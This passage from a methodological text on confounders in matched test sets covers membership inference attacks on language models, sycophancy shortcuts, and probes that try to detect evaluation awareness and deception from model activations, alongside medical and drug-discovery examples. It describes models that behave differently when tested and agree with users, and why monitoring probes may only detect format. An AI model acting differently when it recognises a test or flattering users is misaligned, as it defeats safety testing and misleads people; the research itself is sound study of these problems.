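The second analysis avoids this problem because it keeps everybody in the test. The researchers replaced each infected person's recording in the matched set with the most similar recording from an uninfected person, so every recording in the test now came from somebody without COVID-19. If the classifier had been detecting a sound that only infected people make, its AUC should have dropped to 0.5. The support vector machine's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.55, and the researchers interpret the remaining 0.05 above 0.5 as a sign of unmeasured confounders, such as background noise or symptoms that people did not report.

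A real sign of infection could also remain after the substitution if it is not unique to COVID-19. The recording most similar to that of a hoarse infected person probably comes from a hoarse uninfected person, perhaps one with a cold. The classifier would then still score the substitute as infected, even though COVID-19 caused the infected person's hoarseness. Coppock and colleagues had a reason to exclude such signs, since they wanted a sound that is rare in people without the infection. By that standard, the analysis suggests that part of the signal is not specific enough to be useful, but it does not show that this part is a confounder.

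The fall from 0.60 to 0.55 is just as ambiguous. The closest recording is never an exact copy, so substituting it blurs confounders along with any sound of the disease, and the fall does not measure the genuine signal. The researchers call the results of both analyses inconclusive. To go further, a study would have to record the suspected confounders, such as background noise, symptom severity and time since infection, and match on those as well.

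## Matched tests for language models

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular text was part of a language model's training data. Writers who suspect that a company used their books want to know this, as do researchers who suspect that a model was trained on the questions in a benchmark. To measure how well an attack works, researchers need positive cases, called members, which are texts from the training data, and negative cases, called non-members, which are texts that were not in it.

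Most attacks start by measuring how well the model predicts a text, because training makes a model better at predicting the texts in its training data. The simplest attack uses that measurement as its score. Min-K% Prob uses only the words to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. Other attacks adjust for how hard a text is to predict by comparing the model's predictions with those of a second model or with the text's compressed size.

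### Members and non-members from different years

With a small model, researchers can train on a random half of their data and use the other half as non-members. Training a large language model just for a test costs too much, so they usually collect the test set after the model's release. They take members from a source that developers are known to use, and non-members from material the same source published after the model's training cutoff. In WikiMIA, a widely used test set, the members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and the non-members are pages from 2023 or later.

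Separating members from non-members by date makes the labels fairly reliable, but it also makes the date a confounder. Later texts contain new names, topics and years, and websites change their formatting. A model trained in 2022 will probably predict an article about 2023 less well than one about 2015, even if it has seen neither, so an attack can score well without detecting membership. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which attack scores rose as the time gap between members and non-members widened.

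In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built classifiers that never query the language model. Some count words, some search for short phrases that occur almost only in members, and some check the dates in a text. On all eight published test sets in the study, one of these classifiers beat the best published attack. The table gives either the AUC or the share of members found at a fixed false positive rate.

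| Test set | Measure | Best attack | Classifier without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one | Members found at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | Members found at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
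| LAION-MI (image captions) | Members found at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members found at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |

On WikiMIA, checking whether a text mentions a date after 2022 finds 52.3% of members at 5% false positives, more than the best attack finds. Some of the other sets were not public, so Das and colleagues rebuilt them from their descriptions, which makes those comparisons less exact.

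Three of these sets were meant to have similar members and non-members. In the Gutenberg set, both groups contain only books first published between 1850 and 1910. But the non-members were added to Project Gutenberg later, after the site had changed the preface it adds to each book, for example by linking to files ending in ".html" instead of ".htm". Even without the prefaces, a classifier identified 16.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate. In the arXiv set with one month on each side of the cutoff, the non-members came from March 2023, when papers were about 25 times as likely to mention GPT-4 as in February.

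LAION-MI contains captions selected because a classifier had difficulty telling them apart on average. However, the non-members were machine-translated into English, so characters such as Russian letters and non-breaking spaces appeared almost only in members. These characters are rare and would barely affect a comparison of averages, but they matter for an attack that aims to identify a few members with very few false alarms.

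An attack that scores lower than one of these classifiers doesn't necessarily use the same shortcuts, and it may detect some real membership. But on a test set where word counts alone find 94.7% of members, a result of 43.2% is no evidence that the attack detects membership.

In the same week as Das and colleagues, Meeus and colleagues released an audit that used the same type of classifier on every set. The classifier was a random forest, which averages many small decision trees, and its inputs were counts of the words that occur in at least 5% of the training texts. Its AUC was 0.99 on WikiMIA, 0.94 on BookMIA and 0.997 on the full Gutenberg books. Removing the first and last tenth of each Gutenberg book lowered the AUC only to 0.89. The remaining clues included old spellings such as "mediæval" and racial slurs, both more common in books added to Project Gutenberg earlier.

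The classifier scored lower on research papers (0.69), paper abstracts (0.60) and posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange (0.61), but still above chance. Meeus and colleagues identified at least ten new attack methods whose developers had tested them on these sets or on sets built the same way. Comparisons between those methods are also unreliable, because the one with the best score may just be the most sensitive to dates.

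### Selecting texts that are hard to tell apart

One fix is to keep the texts collected afterwards but choose among them more carefully. Eichler, Champeil and colleagues (*Nob-MIAs*, 2024) tried this on Gutenberg books from 1850 to 1910, with 7,300 members and 2,400 non-members and all prefaces removed. A classifier that used only the words still separated random samples of the two groups with an AUC of 0.84, though the team had expected the samples to be comparable.

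The first method matches the groups on the share of each book's seven-character sequences that also occur in a reserve of other members. It draws members at random and then adds non-members one at a time, each time choosing the book that brings the two distributions closest together. Matching reduced the largest gap between the cumulative distributions from 0.222 to 0.034, but the classifier's AUC fell only to 0.82, because books with the same share of familiar sequences can still differ in their words.

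The second method trains the word classifier on part of the data, then selects from the rest the members and non-members whose estimated probability of membership is closest to 0.5. This resembles propensity score matching, with words as the confounders and a narrow caliper around a score of 0.5. A new classifier trained on the selected books had an AUC of 0.58.

Eichler and colleagues then tested several attacks on two language models, OpenLLaMA and Pythia, whose training data include the member books. The best attack used regression to combine 52 others.

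| Selection of books | Classifier without the model | Best attack on OpenLLaMA | Best attack on Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.84 | 0.740 | 0.692 |
| Matched on character sequences | 0.82 | 0.744 | 0.688 |
| Hard to classify by words | 0.58 | 0.634 | 0.670 |

Matching on character sequences made no real difference to the attack. Selecting hard-to-classify books lowered its AUC by 0.11 on OpenLLaMA but only by 0.02 on Pythia. The attack's AUC is still above the classifier's 0.58, so it may detect some membership, but it could also exploit differences that the word classifier misses, such as word order. Oddly, the AUC of Min-K% Prob on Pythia rose from 0.544 on random books to 0.665 on the hard-to-classify ones, while on OpenLLaMA it stayed at 0.52. The selection may have removed a difference that was hiding a real signal, or introduced a new one that helps Min-K% Prob.

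The method also has the usual drawbacks of matching. It can keep at most a quarter of the 2,400 non-members, and it keeps the books whose wording is least typical of their own group.

Meeus and colleagues instead narrowed the range of dates. For OpenLLaMA, they compared papers from February 2023, the last month in its training data, with papers from March. The word classifier's AUC fell from 0.69 to 0.53. Attacks scored close to chance, whereas an earlier attack had reached 0.68 on papers from a wider range of dates. As with any narrow caliper, the result applies only to a small part of the population, in this case papers from around the cut-off. The method also needs a source that publishes a lot every month, which rules out most books.

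### Letting chance decide which texts are members

Some developers set aside a random part of their data before training. The Pile, a public text collection used to train the Pythia models, has such a held-out part. When Meeus and colleagues ran their word classifier on seven sections of the Pile, its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.55. They then ran 11 attacks on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, using six of the sections after removing held-out texts that largely repeated the training data. The 66 resulting AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.54, with standard errors of about 0.013. A few are individually above chance, but the best of 66 results will look good by luck, and any real signal must be faint.

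Even after a random split, held-out text may not be entirely new to the model, because much text on the internet is repeated. On average, 32.5% of the short sequences in a held-out Wikipedia article also occur in the training data. Removing held-out texts that overlap with the training data reduces this repetition, but it can undo the randomisation. After a strict version of this filter, the word classifier's AUC rose to 0.80 on maths problems and 0.86 on computer code.

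Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *CheckMIABench*, using the example of two nearly identical rare documents. If both are in the training data, removing duplicates there leaves one. If both are in the held-out data, and the filter compares held-out texts only with the training data, both remain. The filter therefore changes the mix of texts differently in the two sets. Developers should remove duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it. *A Missing Testbed for LLM Pre-Training Membership Inference Attacks* similarly removes duplicates within and across its samples of members and non-members.

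Wang and colleagues got a random split without a held-out part. Developers usually shuffle the training data and save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. Each checkpoint has been trained only on the data that came before it in the shuffled order. For Pythia, Wang and colleagues chose the checkpoint at step 97,000, drew members from the steps before it, and drew non-members from the next 1,500 steps, which roughly complete the first pass through the data. They did the same at step 400,000 for OLMo, another open model.

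Four kinds of text-only classifier had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505 on this test. Six attacks on five sizes of Pythia had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, and attacks on OLMo had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.521. Min-K%++, a refinement of Min-K% Prob, had the best published AUC on WikiMIA, 0.839, but scored between 0.489 and 0.499 on Pythia in this test. The comparison isn't exact, because the 0.839 may come from a very different model.

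Randomisation is stronger than matching, which equalises the share of positives only across the values of variables the tester chose. If chance alone decides whether a text comes before or after the checkpoint, the expected share of positives is the same whatever the text's date, topic, formatting or other features, including those nobody has thought of. Chance differences can still arise in a sample, but they shrink as the sample grows, and the standard error allows for them. A word classifier that scores 0.5 on a matched set gives weaker assurance, because a better classifier might still find a difference.

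Membership can sometimes be detected despite these near-chance results. Wang and colleagues note that another group has since succeeded with an attack that needs much more computation because it involves training many reference models. Attacks also work when a model has memorised a text thoroughly. Meeus and colleagues tested them on artificial passages that researchers had planted in the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The non-members were unplanted passages from the same generator. An attack that compares the model with a second one had an AUC of 0.54 for passages repeated 10 times, 0.62 for those repeated 100 times and 0.70 for those repeated 1,000 times. Few real texts occur a thousand times, and the planted passages were deliberately unusual, so these figures are closer to a best case for the attacker.

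The main weakness of random splits is that only a developer can create them. Wang and colleagues needed the training data, their exact order and a checkpoint, which the developers of models such as Llama and Qwen do not publish. Eichler and colleagues argue that an attack's performance varies between models, so a test meant to support a copyright claim should use the model in dispute. For a closed model, careful selection may be the only option, and critics can then still object that a high attack score reflects some difference between the two groups of texts other than whether the model was trained on them.

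### Opinions on maths solutions and gender in biographies

Researchers have more control when they can add the confounder themselves. Matton and colleagues did this in their study of removing shortcuts from language models. In one task, a model had to judge whether a solution to a maths problem was correct. After each solution, the user added a sentence saying that they thought it was correct, thought it was incorrect or were unsure. The researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on data in which the user thought that 95% of the incorrect solutions and 5% of the correct ones were incorrect.

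They scored the models on an original, a balanced and a reversed version of the test. They call the original "matched" because it has the same association as the training data. This is nearly the opposite of the usual sense, in which the balanced version would be the matched set.

All three versions contain the same 2,600 solutions and differ only in the opinions, so balancing removes no cases. In the balanced version, 650 of the 1,300 correct solutions and 650 of the 1,300 incorrect ones carry the opinion "incorrect", and the other two opinions are also equally common in both classes. Each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one, so a problem's difficulty can't predict the label.

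The second task was to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the confounder. In training, 95% of the attorneys and 5% of the paralegals were men. Real male paralegals were scarce, with only 48 among the 291 paralegals in the test. Matton and colleagues chose 291 attorneys with the opposite proportions, 243 men and 48 women. Balancing the test by gender required 146 men and 145 women in each group, which means changing the gender in 98 paralegal biographies and 97 attorney biographies.

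The language model Claude Opus made these edits, a second model checked them, and automatic checks rejected texts whose length had changed too much. Keeping the number of edits nearly equal in the two groups prevents signs of editing alone from predicting the occupation. By these counts, though, every edited man in the balanced version is a paralegal and every edited woman is an attorney, so a classifier that detected both gender and editing could still use them together to score better.

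Choosing 48 male and 243 female attorneys to match the paralegals would probably have been enough for a balanced test, without any editing. The reversed version required editing because it needed 276 male paralegals.

The table gives AUCs averaged over six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. The first row gives the AUC of a rule that uses only the opinion or the gender, calculated from the numbers of cases in each version.

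| | Maths: original | Balanced | Reversed | Biographies: original | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder-only rule | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| No fine-tuning | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Fine-tuned with the shortcut | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Same models, averaged over edits | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
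| Fine-tuned on balanced data | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

On the maths task, the models fine-tuned with the shortcut did little better than the rule that uses only the opinion. Even without fine-tuning, the models had an AUC of 0.95 on the original version and 0.55 on the balanced one. They had evidently already learned to agree with the user, a tendency called sycophancy. Gender had a much smaller effect before fine-tuning.

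For the fourth row, Matton and colleagues asked the fine-tuned model for its estimate for each solution under all three opinions and averaged the answers. This raised the AUC from the pooled 0.56 on the balanced version to 0.70 without changing the model, so the model could distinguish correct from incorrect solutions considerably better than 0.56 suggests.

Their theory explains the difference. In the training data, the opinion "correct" is 19 times as common with correct solutions as with incorrect ones, and the opinion "incorrect" is 19 times as common with incorrect solutions as with correct ones. An ideal classifier for those data would therefore multiply its odds that a solution is correct by 361 (19 × 19) when the opinion changes from "incorrect" to "correct". This shift doesn't change the ranking of solutions with the same opinion, but it lowers the pooled AUC, as in the example of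 the two hospitals.

Subtracting the model's average score for each opinion or gender also recovers part of the loss. On the balanced version, this raised the AUC from 0.56 to 0.65 for maths and from 0.75 to 0.89 for biographies. It failed on the reversed version, where the AUC was 0.44 for maths and 0.55 for biographies. Nearly all solutions with the opinion "incorrect" in that version are correct, so subtracting their average also removes much of the difference that the classifier should detect.

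Averaging over edits did about as well on maths as fine-tuning on balanced data when the researchers trained the models to predict both the problem text and the answer. When they trained the models to predict only the answer, balanced training did better, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.68 for averaging over edits.

### Probes for awareness of being tested

If a language model behaves differently when it recognises a test, safety tests may not show how it will behave in use. Researchers have therefore built probes to detect, from a model's internal activations, whether it treats a prompt as a test. The researchers usually compare benchmark questions with messages people have sent to chatbots. The two sets differ in format and length as well as purpose.

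*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated these differences for one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the user messages. To match them, Devbunova divided the benchmark lengths into 30 bands and drew equal numbers of benchmark questions and user messages from each band, giving 1,076 prompts per class. A probe trained on these prompts still classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions and none of the user messages as tests, so the difference in length did not explain why the two groups were easy to separate.

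Devbunova then had a language model rewrite user messages in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions, and the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting the messages in a formal academic tone had almost no effect. The probe also missed all the test prompts in a casual format, which came from a collection of dialogues for testing reasoning. If the four kinds of prompt were equally common, its accuracy would be 51%, compared with 99% on the two kinds it was trained on.

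A new probe, trained on all four kinds, misclassified 7.2% of the reformatted user messages as tests and recognised all the casual test prompts. Its accuracy on an equal mix would be 98%. This is weaker evidence than the first probe's failure, because the new probe's test prompts came from the same collections as its training prompts. The casual test prompts were also single lines of dialogue and shorter than the rest, so the probe could have learned to recognise them by their format or length without detecting that they belonged to a test.

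Format may also be more than a confounder. Multiple-choice questions are more common in tests than in ordinary use, so a model can reasonably suspect a test when it sees one. Devbunova's balanced comparison shows that the first probe detected format, but it cannot show whether the model infers from the format that it is being tested.

Matching the prompts used to build a probe does not fix the test set used to score it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built probes from identical task texts and changed only the words that presented them as a test or as ordinary use. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between probe score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 over 36 combinations of wording. It was positive for 21 of them and negative for 15.

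All these probes were scored on the same 400 prompts. The test prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions, and the rest are real user requests. Noël found that surface form largely separates the two, and that a probe built to contain no information about testing still recovered a substantial part of the published scores. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) has a similar weakness. It builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, but evaluates it on four existing collections of prompts without matching them in this way.

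### Probes for deception and risky requests

Few studies of deception probes report scores both with and without equalising the prompts. *Rift* (2026) does so for length, in a small experiment with 20 geographical facts and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The prompts that made the model lie contained role-play instructions and were longer than the honest ones. The researchers padded the honest prompts with repetitions of "Note:" to equalise the lengths, then compared a measure of how many independent directions the activations span.

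The AUC was 1.000 before and after padding. The average value for lies was 49% higher than for honest answers before padding and 33% higher afterwards, so length accounted for roughly a quarter of the gap in absolute terms. The AUC did not change because the two groups did not overlap in either case. *Rift* concludes that the gap is due to deception and not length. The experiment supports the claim about length, but the lie prompts still differ from the honest ones in their role-play instructions, and the padding adds another difference. Honest prompts with role-play instructions of the same length would be a better comparison.

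*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) studied probes for misleading research methods and removed length from the activations instead of the prompts. The researchers estimated the direction in which activations change with length and deleted it. The probe's average AUC on subjects it had not been trained on then fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Some of that drop may come from deleting genuine signal that lay in the same direction, so it does not measure exactly how much the probe relied on length.

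Many studies use a text-only baseline without building an equalised set. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), word counts alone identified sycophantic answers with AUCs between 0.84 and 0.97, and probes scored only 0.01 to 0.08 higher. Such a small difference is weak evidence that the probes detect more than wording.

*The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of probes as risk detectors, tested baseline classifiers that used only words or characters. Their AUCs were 0.976 to 0.987 on a broad test set and 0.535 to 0.567 on a set of matched pairs. When the training data included matched pairs, text-only classifiers reached 0.865 to 0.955 on four matched sets, and activation probes did no better than these classifiers on the set where the baselines had failed. The pairs evidently still differed in wording that correlated with the label. This need not be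 a flaw, since the wording may be exactly what makes one request risky and its partner harmless, but a high probe score on these pairs is therefore no evidence of information beyond the text.

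## What can remain after matching

If a classifier scores above 0.5 on a matched set by more than chance would explain, it has detected something that correlates with the label. That may be the target itself, a matched variable that still differs slightly between the classes, a confounder that nobody matched on, or a difference the tester created by choosing which cases to keep. Several of these can contribute at once, which is why the COVID-19 audio classifier's score of 0.62 is hard to explain.

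### Telling the four sources apart

Imperfect balance is the easiest to check, because the tester has the values of the matched variables. A confounder-only baseline given exact ages instead of age bands measures how well the remaining age differences predict the label. The tester can also compare results across pairs. With a caliper of two years, the positive case will be slightly older than its partner in some pairs and slightly younger in others. A classifier that treats greater age as a sign of a positive case will do better on the pairs where the positive is older. If a classifier does equally well on both groups of pairs, the remaining age differences do not explain its score.

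If the data include a variable that nobody matched on, the tester can add it to the matching and score the classifier again. An unrecorded confounder is harder to find. The tester can look for one by removing the target from the input, for example by keeping only the silence before a spoken sentence or only the border of an X-ray, and training a new classifier on the rest. If the new classifier scores above 0.5 on the matched set, the input contains a confounder, although the original classifier may not use it. A score of 0.5 rules out confounders only in the part of the input that the tester kept.

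Drawing negatives at random within each stratum creates no new shortcut, apart from chance differences. Choosing negatives by their content, or editing some of them, can create one. For example, the tester might keep the negatives that look least like the positives, or those that a classifier often gets wrong. To check for a shortcut, the tester can train a classifier to separate the kept negatives from those rejected in the same stratum. If it can tell them apart, the selection has introduced a difference that may predict the label.

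No single test establishes that a classifier detects the target. The evidence gets stronger as testers rule out other explanations for its score, and stronger still if the score drops to 0.5 when they hide the target and leave everything else in place.

### Drug molecules and their decoys

In drug discovery, the selection rule created a well-documented shortcut. Virtual screening programs rank molecules by how likely they are to bind to a target, usually a protein involved in a disease, so that chemists need to test only the most promising ones. The positive cases in a test set are actives, molecules known to bind. The negatives are often decoys, molecules that researchers presume do not bind. If actives were heavier than decoys on average, a program could score well by picking heavy molecules.

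*Directory of Useful Decoys, Enhanced (DUD-E)* describes a collection meant to prevent this. It covers 102 proteins and 22,886 actives from ChEMBL, a database of published measurements. Each active has 50 decoys from ZINC, a catalogue of purchasable molecules. According to DUD-E's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the decoys resemble the actives in molecular weight, net charge, number of rotatable bonds and three other physical properties. Nobody tested the decoys, so some might bind. To make this unlikely, the designers kept only the 25% of candidates least similar in structure to the actives.

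In *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks on half of the actives for each protein and 500 decoys, and tested them on the other half and another 500 decoys. The input was a three-dimensional grid of atoms showing the molecule where a docking program had placed it inside the protein. The average AUC was 0.98. When the researchers replaced the protein with a single dummy atom and trained the networks again, the average AUC was still 0.98, and the two versions differed by only 0.001 per protein on average. Since the networks did as well without the protein, they cannot have learned how molecules fit it.

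The molecule's position could still carry some information about the protein's shape. But a simple method that used only chemical structure, and gave each molecule the label of its most similar neighbours, reached an AUC above 0.90 for 97 of the 102 proteins.

### How the choice of decoys leaked the label

The structural rule made almost every decoy unlike the known actives. To take a simplified example, suppose the actives for some protein have nothing in common, so a new active is no more similar to the known ones than an average candidate is. Ranking molecules by their similarity to the known actives should then give an AUC of 0.5. But if every decoy comes from the least similar quarter of the candidates, a new active outranks all the decoys three-quarters of the time and, on average, half of them the rest of the time. The AUC is then 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.875, even though similarity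 has no connection with binding.

Real actives for the same protein resemble each other, partly because chemists develop drugs by varying molecules that already work. Chen and colleagues call this resemblance "analogue bias" and the pattern left by the selection rule "decoy bias". To separate the two biases, they took networks trained only on molecules and tested each one on all 102 proteins. They then replaced the decoys with actives of other proteins, which the selection rule had not chosen. The table gives the average AUCs.

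| Negatives in the test | Same protein as in training | Protein with a similar function | Protein with a different function |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUD-E decoys | 0.983 | 0.835 | 0.618 |
| Actives of other proteins | 0.927 | 0.682 | 0.500 |

The last column isolates the decoy bias. A network that has learned which molecules bind to one protein should do no better than chance (0.500) on an unrelated protein, but it scored 0.618 with DUD-E decoys and fell to 0.500 only without them. In an extreme case, a network trained on molecules for an HIV enzyme had an AUC of 0.998 on an unrelated human enzyme. The 0.500 is an average over pairs of proteins whose scores vary widely in both directions (standard deviation 0.165), so the general pattern has gone, but some pairs may still contain shortcuts.

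The 0.927 in the first column is harder to classify. Resemblance to known actives is a real clue if the user wants more molecules of a familiar kind, but a shortcut if the user wants a program that models binding and works on proteins with no known actives.

DUD-E was also imperfectly balanced. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis that found all molecules heavier than 500 daltons were actives. Taking actives from ChEMBL and decoys from ZINC may have added another confounder. *Molecular function-guided unsupervised similarity-based enrichment for low-data virtual screening* tested models on actives from the wrong protein family, with decoys from ZINC. The models should have done no better than chance, but their average AUC was 0.655, apparently because they could distinguish ChEMBL molecules from ZINC molecules.

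### What newer benchmarks do

One remedy is to use negatives that laboratories have tested instead of invented decoys. LIT-PCBA, released in 2020, contains confirmed actives and inactives for 15 targets, but its training and test sets overlap. In *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark*, Huang, Knight and Naprienko (2025) found 2,491 inactive molecules that occur in both sets, counting molecules that differ only in three-dimensional arrangement as the same. They also built a baseline that involves no learning and ranks each test molecule by its greatest similarity to any active in the training set.

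They measured performance by the enrichment factor, which is the share of actives among the top-ranked 1% of molecules divided by the share in the whole collection. Random ranking gives 1. The baseline's median over the targets was 4.15, the same as for two published neural networks, although its mean was slightly lower (4.35 against 4.66 and 5.21). Huang and colleagues conclude that the benchmark rewards memorisation. The result could also mean that similarity is a genuine clue to activity and the networks add little to it. The comparison is also noisy, because four of the targets have six or fewer actives in the test part. Still, a high score on LIT-PCBA is weak evidence that a model has learned anything beyond similarity. *Benchmarking Single-Pose Docking, Consensus Rescoring, and Supervised ML on the LIT-PCBA Library*, which appeared a year after the audit, still treats the collection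 as unbiased. *Ruby* (2026) raises a related concern about MF-PCBA, another collection of laboratory measurements, because the same molecules recur across public screening data and a model may already have been trained on them.

Another remedy is to choose decoys that resemble the actives in structure as well as in physical properties. Zhou, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TopU-LBVS*, took both actives and decoys from ChEMBL, which removes the difference between databases. For each of 93 proteins, a search procedure chose 40 decoys per active to minimise the mutual information between the label and physical and structural features. The researchers then trained a classifier to separate actives from decoys and rejected any set on which its AUC was 0.60 or more.

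Changing only the test decoys for seven proteins lowered the average enrichment factor across ten models from 21.2 with random decoys to 5.5 with the selected ones. A perfect ranking would score 41. Lost shortcuts don't account for all of the fall, because similar molecules are harder to tell apart even for a program that models binding correctly.

Selecting decoys for their resemblance to actives can go too far and partly reverse the shortcut it was meant to remove. When Zhou and colleagues trained and tested models within these difficult sets, a nearest-neighbour method had an enrichment factor of 0.50 in the top tenth of the ranking, half of what random ranking gives. A method does this badly only if the cue it uses favours the wrong class. The decoys were chosen to resemble actives, and the researchers also kept actives with the same core structure on the same side of the training-test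 split, so test actives were unlike the training actives. Similarity to a known active therefore probably indicated a decoy.

Ivanov (2026), in *In Silico Isomerization Produces Apt Negative Data for VHTS Validation*, generated decoys by rearranging the atoms of each active into a different molecule, an isomer. This matches molecular weight exactly and other properties closely. Yet for several proteins, docking programs separated the actives from the isomers more easily than from the DUD-E decoys. Many of the isomers contained large, strained rings, which the programs penalised. After Ivanov excluded a class of ring structures, the test became harder for many of the proteins. Ivanov considers it an advantage that nobody needs to be able to make these molecules. But a trained classifier might learn another shortcut by telling molecules that chemists have made from those that only a computer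 has generated.

Greater similarity also makes an untested decoy more likely to bind, the risk DUD-E's rule was meant to avoid. As Ivanov notes, the only perfect match uses the same molecules as positives and negatives, pairing each one with a protein it binds and with others it does not. A classifier then cannot tell positives from negatives by the molecule alone. This task is harder for current programs because they have to compare scores across proteins, whereas the usual task is to rank many molecules for one protein.

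Matched decoys alone are not enough for developing a docking program either. *Property-Unmatched Decoys in Docking Benchmarks* (2021) warns that a program tuned only against them can fail on a real library, which also contains molecules unlike any active. The paper adds decoys with extreme charges and others that represent the whole library.

### Can balancing ever be complete?

The history of these benchmarks fits the general argument in *Fighting Bias with Bias* (Reif and Schwartz, 2023) that language data contain too many subtle patterns for anyone to filter them all out. Filtering a training set removes the obvious patterns and leaves others that are harder to notice and study. To measure robustness, Reif and Schwartz therefore recommend training on examples that follow the shortcuts instead of filtering them out, then testing on examples that contradict the shortcuts.

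Automatic methods can find examples that contradict a shortcut. One method trains a model on only part of the input, such as the second of two sentences when the task is to judge whether it follows from the first, and selects the examples on which this model does badly. Another groups similar examples and selects those whose label is in the minority in their group. On MultiNLI, a collection of such sentence pairs, a network trained on a random 79% of the data classified 71.9% of the minority test examples correctly. A network trained on the same number of examples, none of them minority examples, classified 50.5% correctly. On the ordinary test set, the difference was about two percentage points.

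Both networks were tested on the same cases, so hard test cases alone do not explain the gap. However, the gap does not exactly measure reliance on shortcuts, because the second network's training also lacked unusual examples of any kind.

Reif and Schwartz correctly argue that selecting from existing data can't guarantee balance on everything, but their argument is weaker when the tester controls how the data are produced. If the tester randomly chooses which texts a model trains on, or pairs every solution to a maths problem with every opinion, the confounder can't predict the label, however subtle it is. They also direct their criticism mainly at balanced training sets. A balanced test set can show that one particular confounder had inflated a score even if other biases remain, and it is better than their reversed sets for estimating what a classifier can do without that confounder.

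### Signs that a disease shares with age

Age-related features can be a shortcut for a classifier, or they can be real signs of disease. Glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve, becomes more common with age, and both glaucoma and ageing change the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. A classifier may take a shortcut by treating old-looking eyes as diseased because more old people have glaucoma. Or it may detect real damage that resembles ageing, which is called a shared signal. The shortcut would cause false alarms in healthy old people, but removing the shared signal would make the classifier worse at finding glaucoma.

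To address this ambiguity, Brown and colleagues trained 125 versions of a network that retained different amounts of information about age, and checked whether those that retained less treated age groups more equally. The relationship was strong for fluid around the lungs when they had widened the age gap between patients with and without it. They found no clear relationship for acne, although patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The method requires retraining the network many times.

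Sharma designed a test for finished models that turn an image into a long list of numbers, called features, from which a logistic regression predicts the disease. Age corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of features. Sharma estimates this direction by subtracting the average features of younger people from those of people aged 60 or over, and estimates the direction for sex as the difference between the averages for the two sexes. A step called erasure removes both directions from every patient's features, and a new logistic regression then predicts the disease from what is left.

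If the AUC falls, either explanation is possible. They make different predictions for matched patients, among whom age and sex no longer predict the disease. Erasing a shortcut should then cost nothing, while erasing shared signal should still do harm. The test has five steps:

1. Go through the patients with the disease in random order and pair each with an unused healthy patient of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years.
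2. Train a logistic regression on the paired patients and measure its AUC on those left out of training.
3. Erase age and sex, train again, and record the loss in AUC.
4. Give each patient the age and sex of another randomly chosen patient, and erase the directions calculated from these false values. Do this 20 times and subtract the average loss from the loss in step 3. The result is the excess loss.
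5. Repeat everything with 20 different random pairings.

The shuffled baseline in step 4 is necessary because removing any two directions can lower performance. In an early layer of one chest X-ray model, erasing the true age and sex directions lowered performance on matched patients by 0.023, but erasing the shuffled directions lowered it by 0.024, so the first drop does not by itself indicate shared signal.

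Sharma counts a result as shared signal if the excess loss averages at least 0.001 and is positive in at least 18 of the 20 pairings. A significant loss on all patients counts as a shortcut if the average excess loss is zero or negative, or if the excess loss is positive in at most 10 pairings. Anything in between is inconclusive.

### Results in 12 settings

Sharma tested three models on glaucoma in two collections of retinal photographs, ODIR-5K and PAPILA, and three models on enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. The table gives the losses in AUC and, in brackets, how many of the 20 pairings showed an excess loss. A negative value means that erasing the true age and sex lowered AUC less than erasing shuffled ones.

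| Condition | Model | Loss on all patients | Excess loss, matched on age | Excess loss, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | RETFound | 0.022 | 0.0080 (19) | 0.0003 (10) |
| | DINOv2 | 0.008 | −0.0010 (9) | 0.0009 (10) |
| | Dual-IFM | 0.021 | 0.0030 (13) | −0.0005 (9) |
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | RETFound | 0.057 | −0.017 (1) | not run |
| | DINOv2 | 0.090 | −0.003 (8) | not run |
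| | Dual-IFM | 0.032 | −0.010 (1) | not run |
| Enlarged heart | RAD-DINO | 0.016 | 0.0017 (18) | −0.0005 (5) |
| | DINOv2-B | 0.026 | 0.0059 (20) | 0.0000 (8) |
| | DINOv2-L | 0.023 | 0.0080 (20) | 0.0002 (12) |
| Fluid around the lungs | RAD-DINO | 0.013 | −0.0003 (2) | −0.0004 (1) |
| | DINOv2-B | 0.022 | 0.0004 (18) | 0.0004 (17) |
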